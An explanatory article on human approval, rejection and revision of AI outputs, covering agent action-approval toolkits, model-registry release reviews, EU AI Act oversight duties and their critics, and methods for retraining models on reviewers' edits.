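# Human approval, rejection and revision of AI outputs before deployment

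## What reviewers decide and what each decision does

In a "human in the loop" arrangement, an AI system's output or action waits for a person's decision. That person, the reviewer, can be a user, an expert, a manager, or someone the system's work affects. The reviewer's decision, called the verdict, can be to approve, reject, or request a revision.

Reviews differ in how much they cover. In an output review, the reviewer judges one piece of AI work, such as a letter, a diagnosis or a code change. In an action approval, the reviewer decides whether an AI agent may take a step it has proposed. (An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as e-mail or a database.) In a release review, the reviewer decides whether a whole model version may go into use. A model version is one saved state of a trained model, also called a checkpoint.

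In a hypothetical hospital, a language model drafts the letters that patients receive after a clinic visit, and a doctor reads every draft before it goes out. She returns one draft because it tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner that she has just stopped. Her decision changes only that letter. Later, a clinical committee keeps a new version of the model out of the clinic because, in a trial, it left out dose changes more often than the old version, though its letters were smoother. Neither decision changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. Changing those requires retraining, which somebody has to decide on separately.

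*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a radiology example with a similar division of labour. The radiologist overrides a single output and corrects the report, a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends use of the tool.

### In, on and over the loop

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a feedback circuit. From the 1950s engineers studied pilots, drivers and gunners as parts of such circuits: the pilot reads the instruments and moves the controls, the aircraft responds, and the instruments change. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points to an early drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors, in which a machine's circuit of sensors and motors can run without a person and a longer circuit includes a person to monitor or reprogram it. Debates about autonomous weapons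 gave the phrase a second meaning. According to LIMSWiki's *Human in the loop*, Bonnie Docherty set out three classes of weapon in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch: those whose action a person must start (in the loop), those whose action a person may abort (on the loop), and those that act without a person (out of the loop). In machine learning, the human in the loop is someone who labels examples or corrects outputs so that a model can learn from them.

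In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the user of an AI agent now combines the roles from these lineages. The user has to prevent accidents, as a pilot does, and authorise serious actions, as a weapons officer does. Developers may then train models on the user's clicks.

Learning from corrections is a loop, as Wilson and colleagues grant, because the feedback returns to the model, but nobody designed that loop for oversight. The AI systems that organisations have deployed for decisions apply a model whose training is already over, so a reviewer's correction doesn't change the model unless somebody has built a way to feed it back. A doctor who corrects a letter may well assume that the model has learned from her correction when it hasn't.

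The most usable test of whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop comes from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), and it depends on what happens if the person does nothing. If nothing goes out, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the output goes out anyway, the person is a switch and is on the loop. On an older scale of automation, the line falls between level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto it. The hospital's doctor is a gate. If the software sent each letter after two hours unless she stopped it, she would be a switch, even though her screen might look much the same.

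Baum and Laux count a person whose sign-off is mandatory as in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become, so a doctor who clicks "approve" without reading still qualifies. They acknowledge that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient, since the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to step in.

Organisations move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" largely to save labour. The blog post *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* quotes a prediction from a May 2009 US Air Force planning document that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions as machines carried them out. According to the document, fifty standing air patrols would need 150 pilots instead of 570 if one pilot controlled several aircraft.

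"Over the loop" is a newer and looser term. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use it for people who set a system's objectives and review its results in aggregate, as distinct from people in the loop, who approve each decision, and people on the loop, who watch for exceptions. The European Union's 2019 vocabulary, which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) repeats, includes a similar term, "human in command", for the person with ultimate authority over the system. Baum and Laux, by contrast, count both setting limits in advance and reading the logs afterwards as being on the loop. Usage is not settled, so a reader who finds one of these terms in a policy should check which decision it refers to.

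That last check matters because one person or committee can hold several positions at once. The hospital's committee is over the loop when it decides which kinds of letter the model may draft and reads the monthly error counts. When it votes on a new version, its vote is a gate, so it is in the loop for that release.

### Output review

When the doctor approves a draft, the letter goes to the patient. If she rejects it, it isn't sent, and she writes the letter herself. She can also request a revision by typing a comment, which the model uses to write a new draft for her to review. Often she corrects the draft by hand instead, which amounts to approving it with changes.

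The software's record of these decisions matters later. In *Phorecaster 365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) describe a design for reviewing forecasts of medicine sales. They have tested its forecasting part only on synthetic data. A reviewer can accept, adjust, defer or escalate a forecast. An adjustment creates a new version that includes the replacement value, reason, supporting evidence, author and time, and the model's original forecast stays on file. The design also records approval and publication as separate events, because a forecast can pass review and still fail to reach the planning system.

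The hospital would benefit from keeping the same records. If it saved only the final letter, nobody could tell whether the model or the doctor had got the drug wrong. It would also lose the chance to pair the faulty draft with the signed letter, and such pairs are the most useful material for retraining.

### Action approval

Suppose the hospital also lets the system send the letter through the patient portal and book a follow-up blood test. The doctor is then judging actions the system has not yet taken.

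The documentation of one current toolkit for building agents, LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, sets out the mechanics in detail. The developer lists the tools that need a reviewer. When the model proposes to use one of them, the software saves the state of the run and stops. The reviewer then has up to four possible answers, depending on what the developer has permitted for that tool:

- Approve: the tool runs exactly as the model proposed.
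- Edit: the tool runs with details that the reviewer has changed. In one of the toolkit's two modes, the model also receives a note that a person replaced its request and that it should not issue the old one again.
- Reject: the tool does not run, and the model receives the reviewer's message as feedback. If the reviewer writes no message, the toolkit supplies one, which tells the model not to retry the same call unless the user asks.
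- Respond: the tool does not run, and the reviewer's words go back to the model as if they were the tool's own successful result.

This list has no decision called revision, so a reviewer who wants a revision rejects the step and writes an instruction, such as to save the file in a different folder. The agent can then make a new proposal. In the hospital, the doctor might approve sending the letter, and either edit the booking from Thursday to Monday or reject it with the comment that the patient has already had the test.

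LangChain warns developers not to use "respond" for a refusal, because the model will treat the reply as a sign that the tool succeeded. A doctor who used it to type "no test needed" could end up with a letter telling the patient that the test is booked. The software can also ignore a rejection. Developers can add a condition so that only some calls pause for review, such as those that change a database. The software checks that condition again when the run resumes, and if the result has changed to "no review needed", the tool runs whatever the reviewer decided. The developer has to make sure that the condition gives the same result both times.

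Other toolkits follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a run that pauses for a decision and later continues from its saved state. The decision may come from "a person or policy", so the reviewer need not be human. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to make the system refuse by default if the review times out. The toolkit from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets an application offer "approve and remember", which adds a permission rule so that matching requests skip the prompt next time. This spares people some of the repeated requests that cause approval fatigue, in which reviewers stop paying close attention. It also turns a decision about one action into a standing rule about what the system may do, and the user may have given that rule no more thought than a one-time approval.

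### Release review

A model registry is a catalogue of model versions, and a release review often comes down to a change in one of its fields. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs such a registry as part of SageMaker, its service for building and running machine-learning models. A version there can be pending manual approval, approved or rejected. AWS also supplies project templates, ready-made set-ups that connect the registry to the software that deploys models. In those templates, according to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, a change of status has these effects:

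| Change of status | What the template does |
|---|---|
| Pending to approved | Starts deployment of the version |
| Pending to rejected | No action |
| Rejected to approved | Starts deployment of the version |
| Approved to rejected | Deploys the latest version that still has approved status |

The hospital's committee rejected a pending version, so the second row would apply in a SageMaker template. Only the field would change, and the old version would keep writing letters. If the committee had approved the version in March and then rejected it in April, the fourth row would apply, and the software would redeploy the previous approved version.

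The registry has no "revise" status. A committee that wants a better version rejects the current one and tells the team what to fix, and AWS provides an optional comment field for the reason. An approved status doesn't prove that a person reviewed the version, because AWS tells developers they can write code that sets the status from an evaluation score. The release review is then an automated check against a threshold that somebody chose earlier.

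SageMaker can retrain a model after a rejection, but only if the customer sets this up or orders it. Each change of status produces a message that other software can react to, and the sample message in AWS's *Events that Amazon SageMaker AI sends to Amazon EventBridge* is about a rejected version. Since April 2021, such messages have been able to start a training pipeline, which prepares data, trains a model and evaluates it. AWS's *New options to trigger Amazon SageMaker Pipeline executions* (2021) gives two examples of a trigger, the arrival of a new file of training data and an alarm about falling model quality. Unlike these triggers, a rejection alone brings nothing new to the training run, so rerunning the pipeline with the same data and settings would probably produce much the same model.

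### What can follow a rejection

At least five different things can happen after a reviewer says no, and they differ greatly in cost and reach.

The option that takes the least work is a new attempt. The software adds the doctor's comment to the prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes, and the model drafts the letter again. This corrects the letter about the blood thinner but doesn't affect the next patient's letter, because the prompt for that letter doesn't include the comment.

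If the same fault keeps recurring, the team can change the standing prompt or add a rule. It might instruct the model to take the list of drugs only from today's visit note, or write an automatic check that holds back any letter naming a drug the doctor has stopped. Such a change affects every later letter without changing the model's weights. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) documents a case from two engineers' diaries. A software company built a customer-support chatbot that drew its answers from product manuals, but the answers often differed from what support staff actually did. The team redesigned the system around human-written procedures and fixed rules for routing questions, and gave support staff a tool for updating topics and logging questions the chatbot could not resolve. It kept a language model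 for narrower tasks, such as identifying the details of a customer's request.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The hospital's team could collect visit notes, pair each with the letter a doctor finally signed, and adjust the model's weights in small steps until text like the signed letters becomes more probable.

Reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights, but it doesn't need a correct letter for the model to copy. The model writes a letter, a program or a person gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring letters more likely. The result depends heavily on the formula used to calculate the reward.

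In learning from human feedback, a model's rewards are based on people's judgements. Reviewers compare pairs of drafts, and developers commonly train a second model to predict which draft a reviewer would prefer. This model then supplies the rewards, because no reviewer could score hundreds of thousands of drafts. Mitchell and colleagues describe training on human feedback as common for modern language models, and Suksakul and colleagues note that accept and reject buttons can leave a traceable signal for such refinement.

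Some verdicts are much more useful for training than others. The signed letter gives the model an example of what the doctor wanted. A rejection without a reason shows only that the draft was wrong, not whether the fault was the drug, the tone or the patient's name. The committee's rejection is even less informative as training data, because it is one verdict on a whole version. Before anyone can train on it, the team has to turn the committee's reason into examples, in this case many letters that correctly report a changed dose.

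Sometimes fine-tuning the rejected version is the wrong repair. If the team finds that the old letters it used for training left out dose changes, it may prefer to discard the version, clean the data and train a new one. Only the supplier can probably afford to train a large language model from scratch, so a hospital would more realistically go back to the supplier's general model and redo its own part of the training.

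The fifth possibility is a rollback, or return to an earlier version, which applies when the faulty version is already in use. Kazemzadeh and Naderi require a rollback to preserve the earlier model together with the data definitions, calibration and formats it used, since a model file alone cannot reproduce the earlier service. A rollback does not undo actions people have already taken based on the faulty version's outputs. In their design, a correction identifies the affected forecasts and the follow-up they need. Similarly, a hospital would have to work out which patients had received a faulty letter and write to them again.

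Fine-tuning and a fresh run both produce a new model version, and nobody knows yet whether it is better. It may report dose changes reliably but explain test results worse than before. Kazemzadeh and Naderi therefore specify that retraining creates "a candidate, not an automatic replacement", whether a schedule or an event triggered it. Reviewers compare the candidate with the current model and the fallback, look for worse performance in the most important segments, and check that it works with the surrounding software. If they promote it, the record includes who approved it and on what conditions. In the hospital, the retrained version therefore enters the registry as pending, the old version keeps drafting letters, and the committee must carry out a new release review.

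## The case for human approval before release

Holding an AI output until a person approves it delays its use, but defenders of the practice believe it prevents harm that later correction cannot repair. *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards*, a short guide from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, describes checkpoints where experts "review, validate, or override AI/ML system decisions before they take effect". The stated aim of human oversight in *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, is to prevent or minimise "risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", particularly those that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements.

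Four arguments support prior approval, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

### What a person adds

The reviewer often knows something about the case that the model does not. If a hospital doctor stopped a patient's blood thinner during the visit and nobody recorded it in the notes, even an excellent model will get the patient's letter wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a comparable example from welfare in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system that checks benefit claims should alert a person, and hand over the case if necessary, when an applicant's income records contradict the declared income or when no document shows the applicant's hardship.

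Even critics of human review accept this argument for some systems. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) grant that review works for narrow AI, meaning a tool for a single task, such as scoring the risk that someone will reoffend. Rather than redo the calculation, the officer compares the score with facts the tool never received, allows for its known error rate, and decides whether it makes sense. The argument depends on people having information the model lacks, not on their being cleverer, so it still holds if the model improves but may not if the model gets better records. If the hospital gave the model a recording of the visit, the doctor would lose most of her advantage in catching this kind of mistake.

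Some actions also cannot be undone. If a letter tells a patient to take the wrong tablets, a corrected letter a week later does not reverse the effects of those already taken. The EDPS describes the time before an output takes effect as the critical window for intervention. It quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that because the harm from government algorithms can be vast and irreversible, "mere reliance on ex post remedies is insufficient". Approval has to come before the first harmful step, which is not always the last one. If a system picks out people for arrest and search, an officer who reviews each case at the station can release the innocent only after they have been arrested.

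Irreversibility justifies prior approval for some of a system's actions, but not all. Suppose one letter in 200 contains a dangerous error and the doctor catches half of these. (The catch rate is invented, and real ones vary a good deal.) At three minutes a letter, she spends 20 hours reading 400 letters for each dangerous one she stops. That time is well spent if it prevents a haemorrhage, but not if a phone call the next day would have put the matter right.

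Someone must also answer for the result. Unlike a model, a doctor who signs a letter can lose a medical licence or give evidence in court. But a signature can also shift blame to a person who had no real control. Madeleine Elish, whose work the EDPS cites, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as part of a car absorbs a crash. After a failure, the EDPS would have organisations examine the alert thresholds, the reviewer's tools and the procedures before asking why the person on duty did not step in. Accountability is therefore a good reason to require human approval only if the reviewer has the time and authority to refuse.

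Finally, people affected by a decision need someone who can hear their objections. The Turing Institute gives the example of a lender whose human underwriters review automated refusals when applicants appeal, and explain the outcome to them. The EDPS adds that complaints from applicants and patients can reveal faults that developers and auditors miss. Appeals require someone with the power to reopen a decision, but not necessarily the person who approved it. For a refused loan, an appeal a week later may be enough. The need for appeals therefore supports *prior* approval mainly where an appeal would come too late, as with the irreversible harm discussed earlier.

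The arguments from knowledge and irreversibility fail if reviewers rarely notice errors. Answerability and appeal would keep some of their value, because a named person could still investigate a complaint and correct an error.

### What the law requires

Article 14 covers only systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. These include software for recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A letter-writing tool like the hospital's might well fall outside the article unless regulators treated it as a medical device.

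The main duty falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system. It must deliver the system in a form that lets the people who oversee it do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate". Take a recruiter who reviews a program's ranking of job applicants:

- Understand: she can grasp what the system does well and badly, and monitor it closely enough to notice anomalies. She should know, for instance, if its developers tested it on very few applicants with foreign degrees. A companion point requires that she can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it.
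- Interpret: she can read the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. A score of 70 might mean a 70% resemblance to past hires, which is not a 70% chance of doing the job well.
- Disregard: she can decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or set its ranking aside and read the applications herself.
- Override: she can replace the system's result with her own. The same provision lets her reverse an output, for example by reinstating an applicant whom the program has already screened out.
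- Stop: she can interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Interpretation is the hardest of these to provide for a language model. The model will readily give reasons for its ranking, but Relins and Birks point to experiments in which a model's stated reasoning often left out the factors that had produced its answer. A recruiter who reads those reasons may think she understands the ranking when she doesn't.

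None of these powers amounts to a duty to approve each output before it takes effect. A provider could apparently satisfy this part of the article with what Baum and Laux call a switch, a person who watches and can intervene. The article requires a gate, or approval beforehand, only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

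The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

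Together, the two articles cover most of what researchers consider necessary. The EDPS adopts four conditions from an interdisciplinary study by Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a means to intervene, enough information, the freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk. A law can require the stop button and the training, but it is harder to require the right intentions or to prove that the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that inspectors can check documentation, security or accuracy against set standards, but that ordinary compliance tests are not suited to judging whether human oversight is effective.

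As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, Articles 14 and 26 among them:

| Systems | Date from which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
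| Most systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in their design |
| Systems that public authorities are to use | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if older and unchanged |

Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were both late. One of the standards in preparation, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on a further extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates that do not depend on the standards.

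An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 gives rights to the person affected, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives powers to the reviewer. Under Article 22, the human may also become involved only after the decision.

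Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might add a nominal reviewer and argue that its decisions are no longer automated. The EDPS, without interpreting the law, calls it a mistake to assume that having a human supervisor makes a decision non-automated. If the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic.

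The main reference in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suksakul and colleagues describe it as dividing risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and including channels for reporting problems and appealing against outcomes. NIST does not intend it as a checklist. Suksakul and colleagues see a gap because a team that follows the framework must still decide who may override an output, at which checkpoint, and where disputes go.

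### Keeping people in charge of the rules

A reviewer who approves individual letters drafted by a model may have little say over the system as a whole. Someone has already set the rules about which letters the model may write and the threshold for sending her a draft, and may have added an automated judge, a second model that scores the drafts. These governance mechanisms settle far more cases than she does. People who use approval loops hope her verdicts will also keep these mechanisms under human control.

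For that to happen, someone with authority must first approve the mechanism itself, including the rule, the threshold value and the version of the automated judge, and record the evidence for each. The model must not be able to change any of the three. Recital 73 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself".

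The software then records each verdict and the rule that applied to the case. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain linking the source data, recommendation, decision, action and effects. Without one, an organisation can count its rejections but cannot trace them to a threshold.

Next, someone has to look for patterns and have the power to act on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore adds two layers of oversight to the real-time layer, where, in its example, a radiologist corrects individual reports. At the systemic layer, a designer studies many cases together and can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. At the compliance layer, an officer enforces the law or a contract and can order retraining based on patient reports. A radiologist's rejection influences the rule only if it reaches the designer or the officer.

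Lastly, approvals expire. For example, a threshold that a committee approved in January lapses in July unless the committee renews it, and until then the organisation falls back on a stricter rule or full manual review. The AI Act's oversight articles contain no such expiry date. The nearest published idea is Johann Laux's proposal, which the EDPS sets out, that overseers should serve limited terms or rotate so that they don't grow too close to the institution they supervise. Expiry applies a similar safeguard to the rule itself. It matters most when nothing seems wrong, because nobody would otherwise have a reason to review the rule.

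In one possible version of the hospital's process, the committee adds an automated check that lists the instructions in the visit note (stop this drug, book that test) and counts how many appear in the draft letter. Drafts that contain at least 80% of the instructions go to the doctor with a green mark, and the rest go back to the model. The committee approved the 80% threshold in January after a trial that happened to consist mostly of short visits.

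In March, the doctors read 1,000 drafts with the green mark and reject 50. A rejection rate of 5% looks unremarkable, and since there are 25 doctors, each has rejected about two letters and thought no more of it. Then an analyst sorts the verdicts by the number of instructions in the visit note:

| Instructions in the note | Drafts that passed the check | Rejected by doctors | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
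| One to four | 850 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Five or more | 150 | 45 | 30% |

In 42 of those 45 cases, the doctor's recorded reason is a missing instruction. The check's 80% threshold explains why. A letter that omits one of a note's four instructions scores 75% and fails, but a letter that omits one of five scores 80% and passes. The check therefore allows omissions only for more complicated visits, whose patients are most at risk from a missing instruction.

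The committee fixes the rule first, though the model may also need retraining. Under the new rule, every instruction about medicines must appear, and the 80% threshold applies to the rest. Raising the threshold to 100% would send back every letter that left out advice to drink more water. The committee tests the new rule on the March letters. It stops 38 of the 42 faulty drafts, and the other four had left out something else, such as the date of a test. It also stops 11 letters that doctors had approved. In seven of these, the omission did no harm because the prescription carried the same instruction. In the other four, the doctor had overlooked a missing dose change. The committee approves the rule until September, and the hospital writes to the four patients whose letters lacked the dose change.

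The pattern of rejections prompted a review but, by design, did not automatically change the threshold. Rejections can also cluster because one clinic dislikes the model's style or a new doctor is unusually strict, and a threshold that adjusted automatically to the verdicts would shift with those quirks without anyone deciding that it should.

This kind of loop learns only from what reviewers reject, which is a serious weakness. If the doctors had trusted the green mark and clicked "approve", the rejection rate would have been close to zero and the 80% would have looked like a success. Drafts that fail the check never reach a doctor, so a threshold that is too strict produces no rejections either. The hospital needs some evidence from outside the same group of tired reviewers. The EDPS suggests two suitable sources, complaints from the people affected and independent checks on a sample of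 cases, with more sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

### Approval as cover for a flawed system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) contains the best-known objection to requiring human approval. Many laws let a government use an algorithm if a human has some control over the final decision, on the assumption that the human will prevent harm. An agency meets this condition even if people cannot actually oversee the algorithm, in which case the policy ends up "alleviating scrutiny of government algorithms without actually addressing the underlying concerns". On this view, requiring approval can be worse than not requiring it, because without the requirement the agency would have had to defend the algorithm on its merits.

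Poland's employment offices are an example of the arrangement Green has in mind. From 2014 to 2019, according to the EDPS, they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, so on paper people made the decisions. But the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

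A willing reviewer may also fail to correct a biased system. The EDPS reports on experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS largely accepts the objection, warning that relying on human operators as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems. It would add earlier barriers by banning systems that violate fundamental rights and requiring public evaluation and approval before any other controversial system goes into use. Laux's proposal also puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which would have to justify deploying the system, publish test results on how well its human oversight performs, and disclose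 whether that oversight is genuine or symbolic.

This reply seems right. Green's claim applies only when people can't oversee the algorithm as intended, so it doesn't count against reviewers who demonstrably can. But it does mean that having a reviewer is no evidence that a system is safe. Requiring approval before release doesn't solve this problem by itself, since that review can be symbolic too. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group beforehand, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Whether the people who review new models at AI companies have that power is a separate question.

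### The time that proper review takes

Relins and Birks object on different grounds. They focus on general-purpose AI built on large language models, which police forces are adopting to draft reports, triage demand and summarise intelligence. A narrow tool gives an officer a score to weigh, but a language model gives her a finished analysis that she would otherwise have written herself. They argue that to find an error in it, she must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the system has contributed nothing, or work it out herself, which repeats the work the system was supposed to save. Police forces therefore cannot have both the time savings and the careful review they expect.

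They add that writing quality is a poor guide to content quality. They cite a study of 19 language models with nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

For many ordinary tasks, people can review a model's output carefully and still save time, because checking an output often takes less time than producing it. A hospital doctor who has seen a patient already knows what the letter should contain. If the letter takes ten minutes to write and three to check, she saves seven minutes without being less careful. A programmer also saves time when she can test a piece of code faster than she could have written it.

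The objection is much harder to answer when the reviewer has not seen the underlying material. Suppose an officer receives a two-page summary of a 300-page case file. She can read the summary in five minutes, but she has to read the file to be sure the summary omits nothing important. Links from each statement to its source page would help her confirm what the summary includes, but they would not show her a witness it left out. The force has to either accept a partial check or give up most of the time the summary saves, and it ought to decide openly which it wants.

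Checking thoroughly only when the stakes are high requires knowing the stakes in advance, and Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can. A summary of an incident report looks routine, but a supervisor may later rely on it to decide whether a child needs protection. They recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where these are adequate, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers know how to evaluate them for particular policing tasks. The case for a pause is strongest for summaries and assessments that nobody will check against the file, and weak for a report that an officer dictates and then corrects from her own memory of the incident.

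## The case for retraining models on reviewers' decisions

Careful review is expensive, and advocates of retraining consider it a waste if a doctor's correction to an AI-drafted letter fixes only that letter. The correction shows what the model got wrong, so they argue that it should also improve the letters the model drafts later.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for AI agents in general. Experts who write training examples cost a lot, and a model that copies them can't easily go beyond what they know. Users correct the model's work for free, and they have a reason to get it right because they need a result that works. *Echo* therefore treats the user's final version as the correct answer.

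One test of this approach used a Tencent Cloud tool that suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types. Each of the 50,000 training examples paired the code around the cursor with the code the programmer eventually left at that spot. A second language model shortened that code to the length of one suggestion, and automatic checks removed faulty code and passwords. Inside the company, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Outside users accepted 37.6% of the retrained model's suggestions, against 25.0% for the older model. The tool's share of all code written also rose (from 36.1% to 40.6% among outside users), so the higher acceptance rates don't seem to come mainly from offering fewer and easier suggestions.

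The weak point is the assumption that the user's final version is right. Dong and colleagues concede that it may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick fix that the programmer means to replace. A doctor in a hurry might likewise correct the drug in a letter but leave in a confusing paragraph, and a model trained to copy the letter will copy that paragraph too.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

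Copying the final version is only one way to use an edit. The record of an edited letter has three parts: the visit note, x; the model's draft, y; and the letter the doctor signed, y′. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three training methods that use such records. In the formulas below, π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the text y given x, and π₀ is the same model before this training.

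Imitation adjusts the weights to maximise the average, over all the edits, of

log π(y′ | x)

so that the signed letters become more probable. This works well if the doctor fixes everything that is wrong with a draft. It fails if she improves the draft only part of the way, since the model then aims at a mediocre letter.

Preference learning assumes only that the signed letter is better than the draft, which may be true even if neither is good. It needs a measure of how much training has raised the probability of a text:

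r(y) = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

This is zero before training, positive for a text that has become more probable and negative for one that has become less so. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), maximises the average of

log σ(β[r(y′) − r(y)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Before training, r is zero for both texts, so σ is 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training raises r to 4 for the signed letter and lowers it to −6 for the draft, the difference is 10 and σ(0.1 × 10) is 0.73, so the objective has improved.

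DPO fails if the pairs on file don't cover the kinds of letter the retrained model might write, or if people's edits often make a text worse. Unlike imitation, it also learns nothing from a letter the doctor signed unchanged, because y and y′ are then the same text and the difference stays at zero whatever the model does.

The remaining method treats the amount of editing as a cost, c = Δ(y, y′). In their experiments, Misra and colleagues measure it by counting the words or other small units that the user inserted, deleted or replaced, and dividing by the length of the draft. Training on this cost has two stages. A cost model, f, first learns to predict how much editing a draft will need, by minimising the average of

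(f(x, y) − c)²

Reinforcement learning then has the language model write new letters for the same visit notes, and minimises the average of

f(x, y) + β r(y)

where the second term keeps the model near its starting point. The trouble is that f has learned only from the old model's drafts, so it may predict a low cost for a strange letter that a doctor would have to rewrite. As a remedy, the paper replaces f with the highest cost that any cost model consistent with the records would predict. That is impractical to compute, so the researchers analysed this method without running it. Their analysis favours it where the old model already writes something close to the ideal letter fairly often and the cost follows a simple pattern.

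A hospital would have a more basic problem if it trained a model to minimise editing. Changing "continue" to "stop" edits one word, while rewriting a stiff greeting might take ten. Training would therefore reward the model more for improving the greeting than for getting the instruction right.

To compare the other methods, Misra and colleagues had one language model write summaries and e-mails and had another play the user who edits them. The simulated user had hidden style preferences that varied with the type of source text. A "strong" user edited for all the preferences at once, while a "weak" user edited for only some of them each time. The training sets contained 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for e-mails.

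The researchers also tried two combinations. One adds the imitation and preference objectives together in a single training run. The other trains several models separately and chooses among them during use, by picking the model with the lowest value of

average editing cost so far − α√(log t / N)

where t is the number of texts so far, N is how often that model has had a turn and α is a setting. The subtraction gives rarely used models another chance. In the results below, a cost of 1 means that the number of changes equalled the length of the draft. The strong user did the editing in every test, whichever user had supplied the training data.

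| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | E-mails, trained on strong user | E-mails, trained on weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives in one run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

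Imitation nearly halved the editing of summaries when it learned from thorough edits but had almost no effect with partial ones, as the theory predicts. In one case, DPO did worse than no retraining. Models trained with it tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output. Adding the objectives together gave by far the best summaries but barely helped with e-mails when the edits were partial. Choosing among models was rarely the best option, but it was never a bad one. Its worst shortfall from the best method averaged 0.159, though the single combined run was almost the same at 0.161.

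A team that wants to learn from edits has good reason to combine methods and test the result on its own task. It is unclear how large the gain would be with real people. Simulated users read every draft and never get tired, but a doctor at the end of a clinic may be tired and leave some drafts unread.

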